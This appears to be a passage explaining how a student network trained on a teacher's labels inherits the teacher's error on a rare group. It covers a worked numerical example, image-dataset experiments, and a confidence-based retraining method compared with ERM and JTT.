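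Suppose the rare group makes up 5% of the teacher's data and half of the test data. The teacher's term is then (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20. If the rare group also makes up 5% of the unlabelled data, the student's term is zero. If the unlabelled data are balanced, the student's term is also about 0.20, so the student inherits the whole error. This happens because the student learns the teacher's average behaviour on the unlabelled data, and the teacher is most accurate on the mix of groups it trained on. When the two networks represent the groups in similar ways, the student inherits some of the error even if the rare group's share is the same in the teacher's data and the unlabelled data.

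Experiments on four image datasets, in which only the last layer of each network was trained, followed the same pattern. The student's lead over the teacher shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced if the teacher had learned from skewed data, but more balanced unlabelled data helped the student if the teacher had learned from balanced data.

The counterpart of ERM here is ordinary fine-tuning on all the teacher's labels. Liu and colleagues improved on it by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that limits the effect of wrong labels. Average accuracy rose by a relative 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21%. With a skewed teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the confident subset contained fewer examples from the rare group. JTT does the reverse and repeats the examples that a first model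 gets wrong, which makes sense when people have labelled them correctly. Here the teacher often mislabels the rare group, so repeating those examples would teach the student the teacher's mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested no language models, so the size of the effect for an LLM that learns from a weaker LLM is unknown.
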